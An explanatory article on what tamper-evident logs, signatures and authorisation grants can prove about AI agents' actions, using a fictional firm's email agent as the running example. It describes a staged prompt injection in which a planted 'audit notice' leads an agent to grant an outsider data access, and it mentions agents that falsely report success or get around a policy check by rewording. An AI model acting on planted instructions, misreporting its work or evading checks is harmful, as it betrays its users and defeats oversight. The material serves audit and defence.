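# What tamper-evident logs and cryptographic provenance can and cannot guarantee about AI agents' conduct

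## What is guaranteed when an agent's log is called tamper-evident?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools on someone's behalf. It may query a database, run a command or send an email, often many times in a row with nobody watching. If something goes wrong, the organisation that deploys and runs the agent (its operator) has to work out what happened, and customers, auditors and regulators may want to know too. They usually turn to the agent's log. Several recent designs for agent systems include logs that their designers call tamper-evident, which means that a person who checks the log can detect a later change to it. Computer scientists worked out how to build such logs long before agents existed. The logs do provide this guarantee, but it is narrow and easy to mistake for a broader one.

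### Who writes the log

A model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the harness as the system that processes inputs, coordinates tool calls (the model's requests to use its tools) and returns results. Some engineers call it a "scaffold" instead, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reports that the field's terms have spread faster than agreement on what they mean.

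An agent's log is an ordered series of entries that record its inputs, what it wrote and what it did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. It also advises the organisations that deploy agents to protect the log and make it tamper-evident.

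An agent's log is normally written only by the harness, which is software that took part in the events and that the operator controls. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks, the software packages used to build and run agents, and found that the harness was the only writer in all of them. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the software itself. The other three kept a log to which the software could only add entries, one of them with a checksum, but the same software wrote the log and computed the checksum. A language model read the source code and quoted the file and line for each verdict. A second model from another vendor also found no framework with an outside check, but human annotators did not examine this particular finding.

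### Hashes, signatures and time-stamps

Tamper-evident logs rely on a few standard cryptographic tools, including the hash function, which computes a short string of fixed length, called a hash, from data of any length. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires that for an approved hash function it be computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or two different inputs that produce the same hash. NIST's separate standard for hash functions says that any change to a message will very probably produce a different hash. An auditor who recorded a log's hash last month can therefore recompute it today to check whether the log has changed. In a hash chain, each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, so if someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one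 stored in the next entry.

A digital signature uses two keys, a private key that the signer must keep secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes a signature on the data with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check it. A signature that passes the check shows that the data has not changed since signing and that someone who held the private key signed it.

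A valid signature shows that someone who held the private key signed the entry, but not who that was. NIST points out that anyone with a key pair could sign something and claim the signature was the US President's. To link a key to a person or a firm, the checker needs a certificate, in which a trusted party vouches that a public key belongs to a given owner. The owner must also have kept the private key secret, since a thief's signature would pass the same check. If the harness holds the key, a valid signature on an entry shows that the harness, or somebody with access to its key, signed it.

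An operator can set its own clock to any time, so to get outside evidence of a log's date it may send a hash of the log to a time-stamping authority, an independent service that adds the time and signs the result. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), the internet standard for this process, describes the time-stamp as evidence that some data existed before a particular time. The authority receives only the hash, and the standard forbids it to examine that hash beyond checking its length, so it would time-stamp a log of made-up entries in the same way as an accurate one.

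### Seven questions about one email

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a fictional firm whose office agent may read one matter folder (the documents on a single piece of client business), summarise it and email documents. The firm says publicly that a person approves every external email. Its more exact written policy requires every external email with an attachment to fall within a grant, which is a permission that a signed-in person approved beforehand and a separate authorisation server issued and recorded. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash.

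On 6 March 2026 the agent sends an email with an attachment to press@example.net. The agent's log has an entry for it, numbered tx-23, which gives the recipient, the attachment's hash and a confirmation by a user called Alvarez in the agent's chat window. Someone who later picks up this log could ask seven different things about it:

1. Is the log unchanged? This property is integrity: the record has not changed since its writer wrote it.
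2. Which key signed it?
3. By when did it exist?
4. Does it contain every event? This is completeness: every event of the relevant kind is in the record.
5. Are its entries true? This is accuracy: what an entry describes did happen.
6. Did someone with the right to do so authorise each action?
7. Did anyone intend each action, and was it acceptable?

In the best case for integrity, key and date, the log's hash chain is unbroken, its signature checks out against the firm's certified key, and an outside authority time-stamped its latest hash on the evening of 6 March. The auditor then knows that the log existed by then, byte for byte, and that the firm's key signed it. This is useful, but it adds no evidence about completeness, accuracy, authorisation or intent.

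A tamper-evident log is not guaranteed to be complete. The agent might have sent another email an hour earlier that the harness never logged, and the chain would show no break because it links only the entries that exist. In Zhao's case, the agent's signed and verified log has three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, the server through which all its external email passes, recorded four.

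A very similar problem occurred in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read and summarise a company's files. In July 2025, as heise's *AI assistant* reported, Zack Korman, the technology chief of a start-up, noticed gaps in Copilot's audit log. The log normally showed each file that Copilot had opened for a user, but if the user asked for a summary without a link to the file, it showed no access. Korman's own account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, adds that the gap could arise by accident, that Microsoft fixed it in August, and that the company said it had no plans to inform customers. Nobody had tampered with the log, so a hash chain over it would have verified despite the missing entries.

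Completeness also depends on which events count as relevant. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical log that shows an agent querying customer records and then sending an email. The log omits the agent's first attempt to send a different email, which a policy check blocked before the agent changed the content and tried again. Although the log includes every email that was sent, an auditor could not use it to tell whether the agent had complied with the rule from the start or found a way around it.

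A tamper-evident log can be inaccurate by accident. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) deals with the software layer that permits or refuses an agent's tool calls and records each decision. If that layer records a decision and then fails to deliver it, the log contains an action that may never have run. A log can also be made inaccurate deliberately. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by a coding harness called aider, then made the harness omit a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs. For tx-23, the mail gateway's log confirms that the agent's entry is accurate, because it records the delivery with a matching attachment hash. The auditor could not have established this from the agent's log, however well it was sealed.

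An entry can also be an accurate record of a false statement. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its session by saying it has booked the flight, when the test is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The log would accurately record what the agent wrote even if there were no reservation.

The email logged as tx-23 broke the firm's policy because the authorisation server holds no grant for this recipient and this attachment. The log entry includes a confirmation from Alvarez, which shows that the agent's own interface registered a click under Alvarez's account. An auditor with only the agent's log might well have mistaken that click for the approval required under the policy.

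Even if a proper grant had existed, Alvarez might have approved it without reading the address, or assumed that press@example.net was the client's press office. Zhao holds that even a complete set of records doesn't reveal the intent behind the confirmation. That seems right, because records of approval show what someone approved and only indirectly what they understood. Whether the email was acceptable depends on what the document contained and what the firm owed its client. The hash in the log identifies the file that was sent but doesn't show whether it should have been sent.

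### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

A well-designed tamper-evident log makes alterations detectable, whereas a tamper-proof log would prevent them altogether. Crosby and Wallach did not aim for a tamper-proof log in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, a standard reference from 2009. They assumed that the party keeping the log might be dishonest, and they judged it impractical to stop such a party from altering or destroying records in its own custody, since it can always wipe the disk.

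Crosby and Wallach argue that a log no one examines is not tamper-evident, whatever its data structure, because a log-keeper who knows that an entry will escape audit can change it undetected. They therefore require regular checks by outside auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible. A vendor's tamper-evident log is only part of what is needed, and the customer needs to ask who audits it.

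Their guarantee also covers an event only after it has been correctly entered in the log. They concede that a malicious client (in their terms, a program that submits events) could "insert garbage", which the log would then preserve faithfully. In their design, the program that reports events is separate from the program that stores them, and the reporting program can check on the storing one. But an agent's harness commonly does both jobs, so it lacks even this separation.

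People who build logs for agents do not all mean the same thing by "tamper-evident". *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents that carry out long tasks, lists integrity as a goal and completeness as an explicit non-goal. Its guarantee covers the events that reach the recorder, but it does not promise that all events will. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a wider definition, under which gaps in the record are detectable as well as edits and deletions. Cryptography can reveal that someone removed an existing entry, but not that an event never reached the log. The same paper reports losses of this second kind with no attack under way: when two processes wrote to its audit ledger at once, 9.66% of records were silently lost, and with eight processes the loss was 31.32%. A buyer who assumes the wider definition but receives a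 product built to the narrower one will believe the log is complete when nobody promised that.

### Why integrity still comes first

Integrity is still important. Nian and colleagues divide an audit of an agent into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They call the integrity of the evidence foundational because without it the answers to the other four questions are worthless.

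Suppose, for example, that the office agent's log were an ordinary database table, and a journalist rang the firm on 7 March about a confidential document. An administrator could change the recipient of tx-23 to the firm's outside lawyers, add a grant number or delete the entry. Even if no one had altered the table, the firm could not prove it. The auditor might still learn something from the mail gateway's records, but could settle nothing from the agent's log, because any part of it might have been changed.

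By contrast, a firm that seals its log before a dispute commits itself to one version of events without knowing which version will suit it. If the gateway later shows a fourth email, the firm cannot add the missing entry undetected, and the omission itself becomes evidence. This makes a false or partial record risky for whoever wrote it. However, someone outside the firm must hold a hash of the log from before the dispute. Otherwise, as Zhao notes, the firm could rewrite and re-sign the whole chain, and the new chain would also verify.

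Few agent systems offer even this much. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed gave their records any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. In their own test, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is hardly the obstacle.

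## How do hash chains, Merkle trees and checkpoints expose changes to a log?

A firm can't rewrite its agent's log without being detected if someone outside the firm holds an earlier hash of it. An example log short enough to check by hand shows why, and how much a hash chain depends on that outside copy.

### A chain of four entries

Suppose the office agent's log for 6 March had only four entries. For each entry, the harness joins the previous entry's hash to the new content and hashes the result. In symbols, h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ m(i)), where H is the hash function, m(i) is the content of entry i, and ‖ joins two strings. The first entry has no predecessor, so the harness uses a row of zeros in place of a previous hash. Many such logs use SHA-256, which outputs 32 bytes. The table uses made-up four-character hashes for readability.

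| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the matter folder | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Reads a document | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | Emails the document to press@example.net | b402 | 59da |
| 4 | Tells the user that the email has gone | 59da | e83f |

To check the chain, an auditor recomputes each entry's hash and compares it with the copy in the next entry. Suppose an administrator changes the recipient in entry 3 to the firm's lawyers. Entry 1 still hashes to 7c1e, which matches the copy in entry 2, and entry 2 still hashes to b402, which matches the copy in entry 3. But the altered entry 3 hashes to 1f67, while entry 4 still contains the original hash, 59da, so the check fails at the link between entries 3 and 4.

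An administrator who understands the format would also put 1f67 into entry 4 and recompute that entry's hash, which becomes a90c. No fifth entry stores the old hash, so the whole chain passes. This takes very little time even for a long log, because hashes are fast to compute, and it requires no secret unless the harness signs its entries. In that case the administrator also needs the signing key, which the operator has.

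An auditor can detect the rewrite only if somebody other than the log's writer kept the original hash, e83f. A checkpoint is a hash that commits to the whole log up to some moment and is held by a party outside the writer's control. The auditor recomputes the chain, gets a90c instead of e83f, and knows that the log has changed.

Fitting a false log to an existing checkpoint is at least as hard as finding a collision (two different inputs with the same hash), which is infeasible for an approved hash function. Suppose the administrator found an altered four-entry log that still ended in e83f. If its fourth entry differs from the original's, those two entries are a collision. If the fourth entries are identical, both contain the same hash of entry 3, so the same reasoning applies to entry 3, then to entry 2 and entry 1. Because the logs differ somewhere, one of these steps must reach a collision.

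Deleting recent entries is even easier than altering them, because no hash needs recomputing. If the administrator removes entries 3 and 4, the other two still form a valid chain. An auditor who holds e83f and knows that it covered four entries will notice the deletion, but an auditor whose latest checkpoint is b402, from when the log had two entries, will not. The second auditor would also accept two different entries in their place. A checkpoint protects only the entries it covers, so an operator who sends one out every midnight can alter or delete the day's entries before then without any checkpoint exposing the change.

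### Backdated documents and captured machines

In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta worked on the similar problem of dating digital documents. A time-stamping service can sign a document's hash and a date, but a client might persuade the service to sign an earlier date. Their first solution linked each certificate to the one before it, so the service couldn't insert a backdated document without contradicting certificates that other clients already held. Their second solution needed no central service. The document's hash selected several other users, who each dated and signed it, so a cheat would have had to find a document whose hash selected accomplices. Surety, the company that grew out of this work, later printed a hash of its records in the *New York Times* every week. The printed hash served as a checkpoint that nobody could withdraw, because thousands of people had copies of the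 newspaper.

In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey considered a different threat, in which a machine keeps an accurate log until an intruder takes it over. In their scheme, the machine and a trusted second machine start with the same secret key. For each entry, the first machine uses its current key to compute an authentication code, then replaces that key with a hash of it and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the current key. Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so the intruder can't recover the earlier keys or compute valid codes for altered versions of the first 500 entries.

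The protection ends at the break-in, because the intruder then has the current key and can add false entries with valid codes. *Agent Flight Recorder* adopts the same limit for agents. Once an attacker fully controls the host, the system can preserve the earlier history but can't guarantee that new entries are true.

This limit probably matters more for agents than for the machines Schneier and Kelsey had in mind. Their scheme assumes that the machine was trustworthy before the break-in. A customer in dispute with an agent's operator can't assume this, because the operator controlled the harness and its keys from the first entry.

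### Checking one entry among a million

A hash chain is also slow to audit. To show that entry 1 belongs to a chain of 1,048,576 entries, the operator must supply data for every later entry so that the auditor can recompute the chain to its end. Even if the chain links 32-byte hashes of the contents rather than the contents themselves, the data totals about 33.6 megabytes.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, greatly reduces this work. For the four-entry log, the harness hashes each entry separately to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get ab, c and d to get cd, and ab and cd to get the root. Like the last hash of a chain, the root commits to all four entries, so it can serve as a checkpoint.

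To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of two hashes, d and ab. The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes. The auditor doesn't have to see any other entry, which is useful if the log covers several clients.

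A consistency proof shows that a newer checkpoint extends an older one. Suppose the auditor holds the root for three entries, which is the hash of ab and c together, and the operator now presents the root for four. The operator supplies ab, c and d. The auditor combines ab with c, which should give the old root, then combines c with d and ab with the result, which should give the new root. Both calculations use the same ab and c, so the first three entries haven't changed unless someone has found a collision. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

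Crosby and Wallach built their 2009 design around these two proofs. They calculated that a classic hash chain might need an 800-megabyte trace to prove that one event belonged to a log of 80 million events, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes. Their guarantee depends on regular audits, so smaller proofs also improve security by letting auditors check the log far more often.

### One log, two histories

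Inclusion and consistency proofs don't prevent an operator from keeping two logs. In one, entry 3 could name press@example.net, and in the other, the lawyers. The firm could show the first log to its insurer and the second to its client, sign checkpoints for both, and keep adding to both as the agent works. Each reader would receive valid proofs, and neither could detect the problem alone. Engineers call this a split view, or equivocation. If the insurer and the client compared checkpoints, they would find different roots for a log of the same size, both signed by the firm, which would be strong evidence of misconduct.

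This problem arises on the scale of the web in Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging website certificates. In 2011 intruders compromised DigiNotar, a company whose certificates browsers relied on to confirm that a website was genuine. Google engineers then proposed recording certificates in public Merkle-tree logs, where website owners could look for any they had never requested. The internet standard followed in 2013, and since April 2018 the Chrome browser has required logging for all new certificates. A log may answer a submission with a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, currently up to 24 hours, so a certificate can still be in use before it appears in the log. The standard supplies inclusion and consistency proofs but doesn't specify how readers should compare their checkpoints.

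Some newer designs make that comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that keeps the latest checkpoint it has approved for a log. The operator submits each new checkpoint with a consistency proof from the old one. The witness checks the proof and, if it is valid, adds its own signature, called a cosignature. *tlog witness*, an open specification for this service, forbids a witness from cosigning if the proof fails. It lets the witness keep the failed request, because a bad proof that arrives with the log's valid signature may be evidence of misconduct. *tlog checkpoint*, a companion specification, forbids a log from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect.

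An operator might still show one history to some witnesses and a second history to others. *tlog cosignature* therefore describes how readers can demand a quorum, meaning a minimum number of cosignatures, before they trust an inclusion proof. Suppose f of the n witnesses are dishonest. An honest witness will cosign only one of the two histories, but a dishonest witness may cosign both, so the operator can collect at most n + f cosignatures in total. If the quorum is q, the operator needs 2q cosignatures to get both histories accepted, so the quorum rules out this split view if 2q is greater than n + f. With five witnesses, a quorum of three works only if all five are honest. A quorum of four works with up to two dishonest witnesses, but two witnesses out of service are then enough to hold up new checkpoints.

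The calculation assumes that all readers rely on the same witnesses. If the insurer and the client trust entirely separate groups of witnesses, the operator can show each group a different history. A witness's first cosignature on a log also means little, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with the new one.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder*, a paper from September 2026, combines these techniques in a working prototype for AI agents. Its log records eight fields for each action: what the model proposed, what any policy check decided, whether a person approved, what ran, what changed as a result, which sources the agent had drawn on, which versions of the code were loaded, and which other agent, if any, had delegated the task. The log leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. The Singapore Consensus,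 by contrast, advises developers to capture that reasoning.

The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch, by default 100 entries. It then hashes the new tree's root, M(t), with the previous batch's result to get R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1)). If someone removes a whole batch, recomputing the next batch's result no longer gives the recorded value. Finally, the recorder anchors the log by posting the 32-byte R(t) to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can easily rewrite it. The entries stay off the blockchain, and the operator can encrypt them and give an auditor keys to only particular events.

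The designers tested the prototype mainly on artificial workloads of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tool calls, about 15% of which ran concurrently. They also replayed five real traces from a coding agent, with only 38 events in total. They tested four tampering attacks, each at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The table gives the share of attacks the verifier detected.

| Attack | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees too | With anchoring too |
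|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log into two histories | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the final entry, because no later entry held its hash, as with entry 4 in the short example. No check on a single log detected forks, because each history was valid by itself. The verifier caught the forks by comparing their batches with the roots already on the blockchain.

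These results confirm that the code behaves as the mathematics predicts, but they are weaker evidence of how it would fare against a capable attacker. The hash chain caught an edit because the next entry still held the old hash, so the simulated attacker apparently didn't recompute the later hashes, which a competent administrator would do. The perfect score with Merkle trees depends on the verifier still having the hashes from when the recorder sealed each batch. The designers say that if an attacker breaks in and removes the newest entries, detecting the removal requires a copy on another machine.

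In the paper's detailed measurements, plain logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, and the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The abstract reports the totals, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, as the overhead. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to seal a batch and sign a blockchain transaction, but most tool calls take much longer.

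Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The designers measured the computation each anchor required on a test network, then assumed a fee and a price for Ethereum's currency. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of the log without a checkpoint. Batches of ten cut this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

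If the operator left an event out of a batch from the start, the blockchain would preserve the incomplete batch, because the recorder is not designed to ensure completeness.

### Where to keep the checkpoint

*Agent Flight Recorder* compares five arrangements for checkpoints, including having none.

| Arrangement | What a checker has to trust | What the parties must agree on first | Who can check | Cost per event |
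|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside checkpoint | The operator | Not applicable | The operator | Zero |
| Signed hash | The signing key | Which keys to accept | Anyone with the public key | Negligible |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log to use | Anyone with the proof | Low |
| Time-stamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use | Anyone with its certificate | Low |
| Public blockchain | The blockchain's continued operation | Nothing | Anyone with the proof | Medium |

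The designers intend the blockchain for disputes between parties that never chose a neutral intermediary. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and they accept that a transparency log or a time-stamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for two firms that have already agreed on an auditor.

Even then, "nothing" is a slight overstatement, because a checker has to learn from the operator which blockchain account and contract are genuine, and somebody has to supply the entries and proofs, which the blockchain doesn't hold. The designers acknowledge both requirements. They compared the other arrangements by analysis, without testing them. They also treat a transparency log as only as trustworthy as its operator, although a quorum of witnesses would considerably reduce that dependence.

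For the office agent, I expect an hourly time-stamp to provide most of the protection at very little cost. Under any arrangement, though, a firm could delay its next checkpoint while it altered recent entries, so someone outside the firm has to know when checkpoints are due and ask about late ones.

### When a signature scheme weakens

These designs rely mainly on hash functions, but checkpoints, cosignatures and time-stamps also carry digital signatures, and an agent's log may have to serve as evidence for years. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying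 mathematics while testing unreleased models. Neither the agencies nor the companies named the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that a British official also declined to name them, but called the discovery new and valid.

The NSA gave operators of national security systems a list of algorithms to look for, and outsiders have had to guess why from the list itself. It includes EdDSA, the family that includes the popular Ed25519 signature scheme, and ECDSA signatures on all but two elliptic curves. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which Ed25519 uses, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less confident, because earlier guidance already specified the alternatives that the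 new advisory allows. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance doesn't say any of the listed algorithms has been broken or weakened.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether Valsorda is right, but log-keepers need to plan for the possibility that he is. Sigsum, a transparency log design with built-in witness cosigning, deliberately offers no choice of algorithms and relies on Ed25519.

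Suppose the firm signed its log of 6 March with Ed25519, and a forger later learns to produce such signatures without the private key. The forger can write a different log for that day and give it a valid signature. An auditor can no longer use the signature to tell which log is genuine, and the firm could disown its real log by claiming it was forged. A time-stamp or cosignature from the same period doesn't help if it depends on the same scheme, because the forger could fake that too.

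The hashes would still be useful. The examples on the US list are all signature or key-exchange methods, not hash functions. If a witness has kept e83f in its own records since March, the auditor can recompute the chain and compare the result with the witness's copy without relying on any signature.

If the evidence exists only in signed form, the operator can renew it while the old scheme is still secure by hashing the log together with its old signatures and obtaining a new time-stamp under a stronger scheme. The new time-stamp later shows that the old signatures existed before anyone could have forged them. The internet's time-stamping standard recommended renewal in 2001. It is now hard to know how much time remains, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries and outsiders can't tell whether someone else made the same discoveries earlier. An operator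 with valuable old logs has good reason to renew them before the algorithms' names become public.

The US government wants organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's approach to the change. Under this approach, NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027. For logs, *tlog checkpoint* and *tlog witness* already recommend ML-DSA-44, a version of NIST's post-quantum signature standard ML-DSA.

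The security of ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography. Matishak and Martin quote the company as saying that the results have no practical consequences for today's security systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". NIST (2026) assessed the research and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. ML-DSA is still the sensible choice for renewal, but an operator who must keep logs for decades should expect to renew them more than once.

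Blockchains face the same problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* signs its anchoring transactions with ECDSA, which on Ethereum uses a 256-bit curve. A forger who broke ECDSA could post false checkpoints in the recorder's name. The recorder treats the earliest anchor for each batch as genuine, so old checkpoints would remain valid as long as nobody could rewrite the blockchain itself. But Ethereum's computers use pairing-based signatures to agree on its history, and these are also on the US list.

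### The exact guarantee

If an auditor has an authentic checkpoint for the first n entries of a log and computes the same value from the first n entries of the current log, those entries have the same content and order as when the writer issued the checkpoint. If an independent party reliably dated the checkpoint, the entries also existed by that date. The guarantee doesn't cover later entries or events that were never logged.

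Detecting changes also depends on several assumptions. Finding collisions in the hash function must still be infeasible. The auditor must have a checkpoint that the writer could not have replaced. If only a signature authenticates that checkpoint, the signer must have kept the key secret, and the signature scheme must either still be secure or have been secure when someone renewed the evidence. To rule out the writer showing different histories to different readers, those readers must rely on the same witnesses, and enough of the witnesses must be honest. Someone must also run the check and preserve the entries, because a checkpoint can expose a missing entry but can't restore it.

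## Does a signed action show who authorised it and what they intended?

A valid digital signature shows that somebody, or some piece of software, used a particular private key on particular bytes. Suppose the office agent's log entry for tx-23, the email to press@example.net, has a perfect signature. To conclude that Alvarez wanted this document to go to this address, an auditor would also have to know:

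- who controlled the key at that moment
- what Alvarez saw before approving
- whether the approval covered this email only, or any email
- whether the agent was following Alvarez's request or an instruction that someone else had planted in a document it read.

### Who holds the key

An agent's signature comes from its harness, not from the model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for agents' keys and permissions, called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). A working group of the IETF (2026), the body that writes the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft in September. It is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

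AIMS gives each agent an identifier and a credential that ties the identifier to a key. It also bars the language model from accessing credentials, because text that the model reads could cause it to reveal them, so the harness has to do the signing. A valid signature therefore identifies a piece of running software in some operator's system, and an auditor needs other evidence to connect that software to a person.

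The key may also belong to a company other than the operator. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), written by an Anthropic employee, adapts AIMS for platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform has an issuer for each customer's account, and the issuer signs the statements that the customer's agents present to obtain access. Anyone who controlled the issuer's key could probably obtain access as any of those agents.

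Once a credential is stolen, its use no longer shows that its owner acted. In August 2025 attackers used stolen access tokens from Drift, a sales chat agent made by Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. The companies had issued the tokens to let Drift work with their customer records. Because Salesforce's servers received valid credentials for an approved application, even a tamper-evident log of the requests would have listed Drift as the client.

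The IETF draft recommends credentials that expire quickly, which limits how long a thief can use them. It advises against static API keys, which are long-lived software passwords that anyone who copies them can use. It also mentions keeping private keys in protected hardware, but does not require it.

### How authority passes from a user to an agent

AIMS relies on OAuth 2.0, the framework behind the familiar screen on which a person allows one application to use an account held with another. For the office agent, the usual sequence would be:

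1. Alvarez gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as sending a summary to the client's outside counsel. The agent's software works out which services and permissions the task requires.
2. The agent sends Alvarez's browser to the authorisation server. Alvarez signs in there, preferably with a method that resists phishing, and approves the requested access.
3. The server sends a code back to the agent through the browser.
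4. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token. The token identifies the agent, Alvarez, the service that should accept it, and its scope, meaning what the agent may do.
5. The agent presents the token to the mail service, which checks the token and its own rules before it sends anything.

One benefit is that the agent never needs Alvarez's password. But Alvarez does not sign anything that describes the email. If the token is signed, the server's signature shows that the server issued the permission. To learn that Alvarez approved it, the auditor has to trust the server's record of who signed in and what they accepted. This is usually better than trusting the harness, but it isn't fully independent evidence, because in Zhao's example different teams at the same firm run the agent and the server.

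Some valid tokens involve no user. The IETF draft also describes how an agent can obtain a token on its own behalf by proving only its own identity. A mail service may accept this token as readily as one that Alvarez approved. The policy in Zhao's example therefore explicitly excludes such tokens, and an auditor applying any similar policy has to check which kind the agent used.

The weakest point in the sequence is the first step, where software turns a request in ordinary language into a list of permissions. AIMS does not cover this translation. A separate draft submitted to the IETF describes how, when a request passes through several agents, its original limits may weaken or change at each hop, or an attacker may substitute different instructions. If the agent misunderstands the task and asks for the wrong permission, every later signature can still be valid.

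### A click in the chat window and a grant

Many agents pause before a risky action and ask the user to confirm it. Under the IETF draft, these confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent must tie each one to a grant from the authorisation server before it acts. To get the grant, the agent can ask the server to contact the user through a separate channel, such as a phone notification.

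This rule makes sense because, in a chat window, the harness writes the question, displays it, registers the click and records the answer. A faulty or compromised harness could display one recipient and send the email to another, or record a click that never happened, and its log entry would look the same as one from a harness that worked correctly.

Zhao contrasts tx-23 with an earlier email, tx-19, for which the firm had a proper grant. On 4 March, at 10:02:11, the authorisation server recorded Alvarez's approval of a grant that named the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent logged the email three seconds later. At 10:02:15 the mail gateway recorded its delivery to the same recipient and computed a matching hash for the attachment.

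| | Click in the chat window (tx-23) | Grant (tx-19) |
|---|---|---|
| Who recorded the approval | The agent's harness | The authorisation server |
| What the record of approval contains | A user and a time | A user, a time, the recipient and the attachment's hash |
| Can the mail gateway check it before delivery? | No | Yes, if it has access to the grant |
| Does it show what Alvarez understood? | No | No |

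AIMS does not require grants as narrow as the one for tx-19. It advises agents to request only the minimum access they need, but a token with the scope "send email" would have covered both messages. The firm's own policy requires the grant to name the recipient and the attachment. A firm could therefore satisfy the mandatory parts of AIMS and still be unable to show that anyone approved a particular email.

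The technology for asking for confirmation at the right moment is also incomplete. According to the draft, the existing protocol for approval through a separate channel isn't well suited to mid-task confirmations, and this may need further design work.

### Valid permission, planted instruction

Even if the grant of authority is authentic and the signing key is secure, a signed action does not show whose instructions the agent was following. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a customer's message, and the agent acts on them as if they came from its user.

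The data software company Databricks staged such an attack to demonstrate a defence it proposes. The agent was checking a table of company data, and it had a tool for giving other people access to that table. One text field in the table contained a request, disguised as an official audit notice, to give an outsider read access. The agent granted the access when there was no extra check on the purpose of the action.

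This attacker did not need a stolen key and did not alter the agent or its tools. The agent used its own credentials and acted within its permissions. If the harness had signed its log entries, the signature on the entry for this action would have been just as valid as the signature on an entry for access a manager had requested. An auditor might still discover the attack by reading what the agent had read just before it acted, if the log includes that material.

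Keeping credentials away from the model does not prevent this, because the model only has to request an action and the harness supplies the credentials. Better training of the model may reduce the risk, but AP2, a payment protocol that Google created, relies instead on limits that a user approves and that other parties can check. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and classes all language models and agents as potential attackers.

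### What a payment mandate contains

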